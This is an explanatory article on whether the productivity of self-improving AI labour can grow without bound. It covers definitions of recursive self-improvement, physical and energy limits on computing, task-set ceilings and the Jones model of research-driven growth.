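# Limits on the productivity growth of self-improving AI labour

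## AI labour, productivity, and how self-improvement differs from learning

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve the methods that produce AI systems, so that each improvement can help to make the next. The idea dates from the 1960s but remained a thought experiment until AI companies began to use their models for parts of their own research and engineering. Economists now study the process with the tools they use for growth in general. They ask how much a unit of AI labour produces and how fast output per unit can grow, as they have long asked about human labour.

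There is a simple argument that the figure can grow without limit. AI systems do not tire or age, they need no years of schooling, and they can work on their own design. If better AI improves AI research, which in turn produces better AI, nothing obvious stops the cycle. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the argument works, partly over facts but also in large part because they use "productivity", "self-improvement" and "unbounded" in different senses.

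### Copies, speed and quality

AI labour is the work that AI systems do in place of human workers or beside them. Its quantity is the number of copies running at once, multiplied by the speed and quality of each copy's work. A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own task and working memory, and a company can start thousands of them from a single stored file. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes a threshold from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who study how AI might speed up AI research. In their scenario, an AI company would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 30 × 30 = 900 researchers' worth of labour for each person replaced.

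More workers cannot always make up for lower quality, though. Nine hundred researchers who cannot see why an experiment failed may be worth less than one who can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights quality separately, defining effective AI labour as *N* = *K* · *C*ᵞ, where *K* is the computing power that runs the models, *C* is their capability, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts relative to quantity. *K* covers both the number of copies and their speed, since the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

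Productivity is output per unit of input, and with AI labour the choice of input matters more than it does with people. One human worker is one pair of hands, one salary and roughly one working day, so output per worker, per hour and per dollar of wages tend to move together. For AI labour they can move in opposite directions. Take an invented company with 100 chips, each of which costs 20 dollars a day to rent, and a model that needs one chip per copy:

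| Change | Copies on 100 chips | Tasks per copy per day | Tasks per chip per day | Tasks per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Larger model that needs four chips per copy | 25 | 30 | 7.5 | 0.375 |
| Compressed model, two copies to a chip | 200 | 8 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Original model, chip rent falls by half | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The larger model triples the productivity of each copy, but the company gets less done and pays more for each task. The company may still want the larger model if the smaller one can't do some tasks. Compression makes each copy slightly worse but makes the chips 60 per cent more productive. When rents fall, productivity per dollar doubles even though no AI system has improved.

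Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) describes an experiment at the company on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of agents running Anthropic's Claude models closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of about 18,000 dollars, or 22.50 dollars an hour. If each human worked a forty-hour week, the humans gained about 0.29 percentage points per hour of work and the agents about 0.12. A single agent was therefore slower than a human, and the team got further because the company could pay for many more hours. The comparison is rough, because the last points of such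 a gap are probably harder to close than the first, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Even so, the team's total, about four times the humans', does not measure the productivity of an agent, because it leaves out the number of hours worked.

Productivity can also be measured per unit of human time, which is the measure companies like to report. Favaro and Clark observe that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. Output per employee can therefore rise sharply while output per chip stays flat.

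### Five ways of getting better

People learn, and so do machines in a loose sense. Four questions help show how recursive self-improvement would differ from all earlier learning.

| Way of getting better | What changes | Who designs the process of change | Can others copy the gain? | Does it raise the ability to make the next gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person practises | Connections between nerve cells | Evolution, with some help from teachers | Only through teaching, person by person | Somewhat: study habits improve, the brain's way of learning stays |
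| Training of a model | The model's weights | Human engineers | Yes, exactly | No: the training method stays as it was |
| Learning within one task | The text in the model's working memory | Engineers and the user | Yes, if someone saves the text | A little, until the task ends |
| Self-play, as in AlphaZero | The model's weights | Human engineers | Yes, exactly | Partly: better play supplies better practice |
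| Recursive self-improvement | The process itself: code, data, design, tools | AI systems, alone or with people | Yes, including the better process | Yes, so far as the gain includes skill at AI research |

Practising the piano changes a person's brain, but it doesn't change the rule by which brains rewire, which evolution fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", used this distinction in a 2008 discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias. A reader objected that brains do change, since people grow new brain cells and the area that serves the fingers expands in blind people who read braille. Yudkowsky answered that by "constant brains" he meant brains whose adaptation algorithms stay constant, even when their connections change. Another reader added that humans can copy knowledge from one another but not cognition, and that AI systems need not share this limit.

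Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. An algorithm compares the model's output with examples or with a score, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights are saved as a file, so once one copy of the model has a skill, ten thousand copies can have it immediately. But training does not change the training method itself. A model can also learn within a task, without any change to its weights, by reading worked examples, error messages or its own notes. It then does better for the rest of the session, but this improvement is lost when the session ends unless someone has stored the notes.

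AlphaZero is the hard case for the distinction between self-improvement and learning. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the program in 2017, and it reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It played against itself, using a neural network to guide its search for good moves, and the games became training data for the next version of the network. A stronger player produced better games, which trained a still stronger player. People sometimes cite this feedback loop as a small model of self-improvement. But the feedback works only through the quality of the games. Human engineers wrote the search procedure, the network and the training rule, and AlphaZero could not rewrite them however well it played. Its improvement at chess also has a ceiling, which is perfect play.

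That leaves the last column of the table. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the criterion as getting better at getting better. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, infers that a system that merely improves itself makes linear gains, while one that improves its ability to improve makes gains that compound. From a starting value of 100, fifty steps of 10 points each lead to 600, while fifty steps of 10 per cent each lead to about 11,700. Compounding does not follow from the definition, although the entry presents it as if it did. A researcher can become 10 per cent more able every year and still discover less each year if the remaining discoveries get harder faster than she improves.

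The test is also a matter of degree, since students learn how to study and scientists invent instruments that speed up science. Several readers on Overcoming Bias objected that computers have helped to design the next generation of computers for decades, and asked what was new. Yudkowsky replied that no earlier feedback loop had reached the level of the thinking itself, and that trends from a time without such a loop cannot be extrapolated to a time with one.

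### From Good to Yudkowsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make.

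Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out the step that Good left implicit, that the process repeats. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. But the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is. If the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, every machine is better than its predecessor, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers saw in 2010 that the argument needs a further premise, which he named the proportionality thesis. As Cunningham quotes it, the thesis is that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's "unquestionably", since ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run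 short of some input.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave several reasons why AI might quickly surpass the human level by a wide margin, including "recursive self-enhancement", the ability to add hardware, and the faster clock speed of transistors compared with neurons. More and faster hardware increases the amount of AI labour without any recursion. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" as a system built for self-understanding and self-modification. His December 2008 blog post gave a more precise account, which later writers return to. *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the post's central description of recursion as what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

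Yudkowsky predicted from this that a process that feeds its own gains back into itself should either stall or grow explosively, and that only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would let it advance at a steady, human-looking pace. One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that research within a single domain yields logarithmic returns, so constant progress takes exponentially growing resources, as with the rising investment behind faster chips. Others doubted that a real process would lack negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for an example of such feedback other than diminishing returns, and asked why the AI would not simply remove the obstacle.

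Later growth theory supports Yudkowsky on a narrow point. If all outside inputs stay constant, steady exponential growth requires an exact balance between fading and accelerating. But outside inputs have not stayed constant. When the number of researchers and the amount of computing grow every year, progress can be steady despite diminishing returns, without that exact balance. Yudkowsky's dilemma therefore applies only if AI labour has become the main input driving progress.

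### Rival definitions, and whose "self" improves

By 2026 the term had spread from forums to company announcements, and people were using it in more senses. A research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorts these senses by how much feedback each requires. For the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, the term applies whenever models' abilities feed back into improving models. Lambert requires feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential. In Interconnects he sets three conditions: the loop is closed, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction does not cancel the gains. (He expects that it will, hence "lossy" in his title.) Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

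Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement in 2026 that "we are not there yet". At about the same time, according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it could see early signs of it in today's systems. The two statements may reflect different definitions rather than a disagreement about the state of the technology. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds while people stay involved.

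Cunningham and colleagues do not use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress in AI capabilities that speeds up while outside inputs such as human labour and training compute do not grow. Self-sustaining acceleration and full automation can each occur without the other. Progress could slow year after year in a laboratory with no human researchers because the easy discoveries are gone, while it could accelerate in a laboratory with a constant staff of a thousand, since the definition allows human staff as long as their number does not rise. The broad sense of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that makes AI, is useful because it leaves the speed of the process open. Forethought uses the term this way, for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing most of it.

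Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. No current model makes itself more capable by rewriting itself. Claude writes code that people at Anthropic review, and the code helps to train another model on data from many sources, using chips that other companies make. A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers build other, better AI, from a "hard" one, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps the same memories and goals. Present practice resembles the easy version, in which a lineage or a production process improves, rather than an individual system improving itself.

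Salvaggio's own concern is the quality of the loop's inputs. Each automated step replaces human judgement with a signal, such as whether code passes a test, and the step is only as good as that signal. He adds that AI agents currently run as many instances of the same training, so without fresh variety they may converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

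His question about where to draw the system's boundary has no single right answer, but the choice determines what counts as self-improvement. If the system is the model alone, hardly anything counts, because people and chips do so much of the work. Economies have improved themselves for centuries, so self-improvement is nothing new if the system is the whole economy. Economists make the boundary explicit by listing which inputs they hold constant, since only the other inputs can grow through the self-improvement loop. A claim that AI improves itself "given enough compute" puts chip factories outside the boundary, so we can infer little from it about a world where chips are scarce.

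### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Someone who says that the productivity of AI labour can grow without bound may mean only that it can reach a very high level. For example, AI labour might become a thousand times as productive per dollar as it is now and then stop improving. That would transform economies, but productivity would still be bounded.

They may also mean steady exponential growth. Productivity that doubles every year is about a thousand times as high after ten years and a million times as high after twenty. It grows without limit, but its growth rate stays the same.

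Or they may mean growth that accelerates by itself, with each doubling quicker than the one before. Cunningham records that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of explosion. In "Type I", the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In "Type II", output becomes infinite at a definite date. If successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), growth gets ever faster, but the total time also grows without limit, so output never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5), infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this second pattern, in which a model of AI progress has capability reaching infinity in finite time. Nobody expects the world to follow such a model to the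 end. David Roodman, who fitted one to the long history of world output, remarked that growth "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

Looser uses are also common. Davidson has used "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and William Nordhaus has used "singularity" to mean economic growth above 20 per cent a year. An economy could cross either threshold without its output ever becoming infinite.

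Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Productivity growth can accelerate briefly before productivity levels off at a modest ceiling, as when AI speeds up one part of model training until the remaining parts limit the overall pace. Productivity can also reach a very high level without accelerating if it keeps growing for long enough.

### Elasticity, computing power and a score for capability

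Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of research output to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 1 per cent more researchers produce about 0.5 per cent more output. If that figure holds over a wide range, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.41. Economists like elasticity because it has no units, so they can compare the response to more researchers with the response to more chips. Whether AI progress can accelerate by itself depends on whether the elasticity of new algorithmic progress to the progress already made exceeds one.

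AI research uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute produces the final model that a company releases. Experimental compute runs research trials, such as small models that test an idea and large runs that never become a product. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or do research inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute left for their experiments. Better algorithms ease the shortage. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If next year's methods reach the same level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

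Capability is hard to measure because models take different tests and the tests become outdated. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. They also find that, across models, the score rises by roughly 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Salvaggio notes that benchmarks can cover only the kinds of problem that fit on a test, and the index shares this limit. A rising score may therefore reflect narrow capabilities,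 such as skill at improving algorithms and similar tasks with checkable answers, more than the broad capabilities that most paid work requires.

When capability is measured on the ECI scale, the exponent γ in the formula for AI labour determines how many extra copies of a model one more point is equivalent to. Cunningham and colleagues derive a value between 0.15 and 0.3 from older work on the trade-off between training and inference, which would make one more point equivalent to having 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the same model. They warn that the estimate is out of date and mixes two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. The uncertainty compounds with each point, so over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8, the gain in quality is equivalent to 11 times as many copies at the low value and about 120 times as many at the high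 value.

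## What the absence of biological limits removes, and which limits remain

The argument for limitless productivity usually begins by comparing AI systems with people. People tire within hours and work for only part of the day. Signals travel slowly through their brains, which cannot grow larger than their skulls. They need about twenty years of upbringing and schooling before they can do research. Their skills then decline with age, and most of what remains is lost when they die. AI labour has none of these limits. The conclusion drawn is that, if these limits are what hold down human productivity, nothing holds down the productivity of AI labour.

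According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep or eat, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. In early 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that most of the staff of the leading AI laboratories would soon "neither sleep nor eat". AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten advantages from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages that widen as computing power grows.

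These writers don't claim that productivity has no ceiling. Bostrom writes of "very high physical limits", and Yudkowsky and Soares's site describes machines that approach the limits of physical possibility. The absence of biological limits wouldn't imply that there is no ceiling, because removing one limit only lets output rise until it reaches the next. Removing a biological limit may also raise productivity only once, without making it keep growing.

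### Sleep, ageing and schooling

A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year. An AI system that never stops works all 8,760 hours in the year, almost five times as many. Later models cannot work more hours than that, so this gain can occur only once.

Counting the other interruptions of a human life makes the factor larger without changing its nature. A researcher who lives for 80 years and does research for 40 of them works 72,000 hours out of about 700,000, or roughly a tenth of her life. Childhood, schooling, sleep, holidays and retirement together reduce her working time by a factor of about ten. If fatigue also makes her half as productive as she would be when fresh, the combined factor is about twenty.

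These gains raise output per worker but, apart from the part due to fatigue, not output per hour. AI labour has had them from the start, because chips in a data centre can run day and night, so they don't explain why one model should be more productive than the last.

### Speed

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor ticks about 2 billion times, or ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and light in a cable is more than a million times faster. One tick of a chip does less than one firing of a neuron, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even if a machine needed a thousand switching steps in a row to do the work of one firing, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

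The site presents this as a point about what the hardware permits, not an estimate of how fast any existing model thinks. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. But for tasks that require only thought, a 10,000-fold speedup would increase output far more than longer working hours could.

It is much less clear that the factor can keep growing. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a clock rate of 1.83 billion ticks a second for Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip. Bostrom's figure from nine years earlier was slightly higher. The comparison is loose because the chips are of different kinds, but the newer one gets its power from doing many operations in parallel. This helps with work that can be divided into independent parts, but does little for a calculation in which every step needs the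 result of the previous one.

### Copying and shared learning

Copying removes the cost of raising and educating each new worker. Suppose a company spends 1 billion dollars training a model, and each copy runs on one chip that costs 20 dollars a day, or 7,300 dollars a year. If 1,000 copies run for a year, each costs just over a million dollars, including its share of the training cost. With 100,000 copies the figure falls to 17,300 dollars, with a million to 8,300, and with ten million to 7,400. It can't fall below the 7,300 dollars for the chip. Once each copy's share of the training cost is small, adding more copies barely makes AI labour cheaper, because twice as many copies need twice as many chips.

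Bostrom also expects identical copies to work together better than people do, because members of a human group want different things, while copies of one program can all share the same goals. This gain is also limited. If an organisation loses half its effort to internal conflict and misunderstanding, better coordination can at most double its output.

Shared learning is more complicated, because it does lead to continuing growth. Suppose a firm has 100 people, each of whom learns one useful lesson a year and retires after 40 years. If their ages are evenly spread, the average employee knows 20 lessons, and this number never rises because each retirement takes 40 lessons out of the firm. If nobody retired or forgot anything, the average would rise by one lesson a year for as long as there were new lessons to learn. If the workers also pooled what they learned, as copies of a program could,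 the average could rise by up to 100 lessons a year, or fewer if several of them learned the same thing.

The growth is linear, though, so its percentage rate falls. One more lesson is a gain of 5 per cent on 20 lessons but only 0.5 per cent on 200. Pooling makes the growth faster, but it stays linear. Human societies already have part of this advantage, because books preserve knowledge after their authors die. Transferring lessons between machines also has difficulties. Bostrom notes that copies need a common format for their memories, and Genewein and colleagues note that a record of what another system saw and did may not be enough to learn how to act.

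### The ability to be redesigned

Unlike the gains described so far, redesign can help produce further gains. A worker that no longer sleeps has more working hours but is no better at finding additional ones. Bostrom points out that researchers can change a setting in software and observe the effect, which is far harder with a living brain. They might also add new parts, such as dedicated machinery for programming or engineering. The brain has such machinery for vision, which is why seeing feels easy, but not for those tasks. Kaj Sotala, who surveyed the advantages of digital minds, adds that such a mind can move to more powerful hardware, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

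Redesign is the only advantage on the list that could drive growth by itself, because recursive self-improvement works through it. Long hours, high speed and many copies contribute indirectly by increasing the amount of research on the next design. Each does so by a given factor, and the pace then stays at its new level unless redesign raises it again. Whether redesign does so depends on how quickly good designs become harder to find, which the absence of biological limits doesn't determine.

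### Energy per operation

AI systems do not need food, but they still need energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). A single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, or 35 times as much.

Physics sets a minimum for part of this consumption. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Erasure resets a memory cell that may be in either of two states to one particular state. This lowers the cell's entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many states it might be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The heat released is therefore at least *k*·*T*·ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists have since measured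 the effect in the laboratory. Only infinitely slow erasure can reach the exact minimum, so a machine that works quickly must release more heat.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to estimate how many operations a chip could perform per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs only one loses at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought assumes 10 bit erasures per operation. The limit would then be about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of at most about 3 million.

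Present chip technology will probably stop improving long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the limit for CMOS, the silicon technology behind almost all processors. The two main uses of energy they counted are switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor that stored its bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would be too unreliable to use, so they allowed for 10 to 100 times as much, and they assumed that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The energy needed to charge the wires depends on their capacitance and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, and they doubt that the voltage, about 0.7 volts today, can fall below 0.1 volts in a practical chip.

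Because these quantities are uncertain, Ho and his co-authors drew many random combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for the H100's higher numerical precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could plausibly be 40 times or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The energy efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs, had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

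The estimate also implies a limit on productivity per dollar. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free, the same computing would cost one eleventh as much. If they also became 200 times as energy-efficient, it would cost about 1/2,200 as much as in 2023. After that, only cheaper electricity or better software could reduce the cost of AI labour further.

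Other hardware might go beyond the limits of CMOS, and in principle even beyond Landauer's bound. The bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing and could run each step backwards would escape it. Ho and colleagues leave such reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware. Forethought treats it as a reason the true ceiling may be higher.

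### Distance, heat and supply

Light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 GPU, so parts of a machine that must respond to each other every cycle have to be close together. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts are to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can occupy at most 0.11 cubic metres, while an optical system could be as large as a dwarf planet. But larger systems have longer signal delays, and these matter more the faster a system thinks. A signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres. For a system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, that is like a person waiting more than two minutes for each message.

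Packing processors closely together makes their heat harder to remove. Doubling every dimension of a solid block of processors gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so twice as much heat must pass through every square centimetre. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole data centres. It translates power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth into upper bounds on the rate of improvement, and derives conditions under which these bounds alone rule out runaway growth.

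The planet also has a heat limit, as *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains. The Earth absorbs about 70 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates the same amount of energy back into space. Fusion and fossil fuels add heat to this balance, so the Earth must warm to radiate it away. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so extra heat equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, before any further effects on the climate. The paper concludes that efficiency cannot get round this limit, which is true of total energy use, but productivity can keep rising at constant energy use as long as the computing done per joule keeps increasing.

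Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025. It thinks this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy capture by about 3,000. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much power. Capturing all the Sun's energy from space would add a further factor of a billion. More power and more chips increase the quantity of AI labour, but they raise the productivity of each chip only indirectly, for example by allowing larger experiments.

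### Ceilings set by the task

Even with unlimited computing power, there would be limits to how far some work could be improved. For example, if a program runs at 50 per cent of the efficiency that its hardware allows, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. If each rewrite closes half of the remaining gap, the first makes the program 1.5 times as fast, the second adds 17 per cent and the third adds 7 per cent. Further gains in the larger system then have to come from other parts.

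For some tasks, we can prove how close existing methods are to the best possible. No method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs can guarantee to finish in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a textbook method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so a superintelligent programmer could reduce its worst case by less than 3 per cent. She might still sort faster by changing the task, for instance by grouping numbers according to their digits instead of comparing them. This kind of limit applies only to the task as specified, and part of the value of intelligence lies in finding a different task that serves the same purpose.

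How near a ceiling seems also depends on what counts as output. Hyperdimensional describes a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing power adds one more "nine" of reliability, taking a model from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9. If each success is worth the same, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time can increase its output by only a ninth. But if a job has 100 steps that must all go right, a model that is 90 per cent reliable at each step completes about one job in 38,000. At 99 per cent it completes 37 per cent of jobs, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent. An improvement that looks small for single steps can therefore turn a useless worker into a good one. The ceiling is then close again, because the model cannot complete more than 100 per cent of its jobs.

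Some errors will never go away. Jafari and colleagues assign every task an irreducible error and measure a system's capability, on a logarithmic scale, by how close its errors are to that minimum. A system whose errors average ten times the minimum can improve by at most 2.3 units. The paper's main theorems nevertheless describe capability reaching infinity in finite time, which cannot happen on this scale if every task has a minimum error above zero.

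Chance and chaos are one source of irreducible error. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, because physical laws give only the probability. Chaotic systems can be predicted, but the precision required rises rapidly with the length of the forecast. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days.

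Lack of evidence also limits progress. In a test of fixed length with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time takes about 27,000 tosses. Thinking harder about the first thousand tosses cannot replace the rest. A medical trial that looks for a small effect has the same problem, and each patient's outcome takes longer to observe than a coin toss.

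Genewein and colleagues describe a general form of this limit. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, define intelligence as average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, so intelligence has a maximum under this definition. No real computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach that maximum. The theory also implies a limit on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data.

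### What "bounded but very high" means

A ceiling may hardly matter if it is far enough away. Forethought tried to measure how far away it is in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware.

| Source of improvement | Room left in early 2025 | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 orders of magnitude | Capability from a given amount of training compute |
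| Chips, present technology | About 2 | Operations per joule |
| Chips, up to Landauer's bound | About 6, including the 2 above | Operations per joule |
| Chip production, energy captured on Earth | About 5 | Number of chips |
| Chip production, all the Sun's energy | About 14, including the 5 above | Number of chips |

The totals are about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all the energy of the Sun. More than half of the first total comes from software, which is also the least certain entry. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and projects that training a future model will take 10²⁹. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, software can improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds four to ten more, arguing that people spend little of their lives in focused study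 and that evolution is a blind search. It uses the middle of the resulting range, whose ends differ by a factor of a million. Only the first five orders have a working example, the human brain. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note.

There is certainly a limit to how good software can get. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, and one of them is the best by any given measure, but nobody knows how good that program is.

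Exponential growth also reaches high limits quickly, because each tenfold increase takes the same amount of time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, growth of 23 orders of magnitude would take 23 years, and using the rest of the Sun's energy would add only nine more years. Some sources of growth would surely stall sooner, but the calculation shows that present growth rates cannot last to the end of the century.

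Within that period the change could be enormous. Genewein and colleagues consider a cautious case in which the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. A workload that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten, when output per dollar on those tasks would be about a million times higher. This would require only continued improvement in chips and algorithms, without new abilities at the frontier, and would not violate any known law of physics.

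However, a million times as much computing per dollar may not produce a million times as much useful work. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or only by a constant step for each tenfold increase. Capable labour also doesn't guarantee real-world results. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research could produce AI far beyond human experts, but considers it unknown whether enough of these AI workers could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years.

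Taken literally, the claim that the productivity of AI labour can grow without bound is false. Physics rules out infinite output and, unless reversible computing works, steady exponential growth in output per joule for more than several decades. It does not rule out productivity thousands or millions of times higher than today's in work that is far from its own ceiling. Some work, such as sorting a list or waiting for the results of a trial, is already near its ceiling. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but consider it unknown at what point the levelling off will start.

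## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Physical limits allow the productivity of AI labour to rise very far, but they don't determine how quickly or in what pattern it will rise. Economists have long studied the same question about human knowledge, and they now apply their models to AI systems that do AI research. In these models, growth can fade, hold steady or accelerate, depending mainly on whether a single elasticity is below, equal to or above 1.

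### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described technological progress with a short equation. Progress in any year depends on how many people do research and on how much they already know:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and d*A*/d*t* is how much it improves per year. *L* is the number of researchers, δ (delta) is a constant representing their basic productivity, and the caret marks a power.

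The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one because researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.41 times as much progress per year. The exponent β (beta) represents "fishing out", the tendency to find easy ideas first. If β is zero, a field that is twice as advanced improves twice as much per year, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. If β is 0.3, the field improves only 1.62 times as much, and its growth rate falls by 19 per cent with every doubling.

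With a constant number of researchers and β above zero, growth keeps slowing forever. Jones explained the long exponential rise of technology by a growing population, which better technology had made possible. In his model, technology growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research labour, where the growing number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, a research workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year keeps technology growing at 2 per cent. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research labour, so economists can estimate it from past data, provided that progress was steady over the period.

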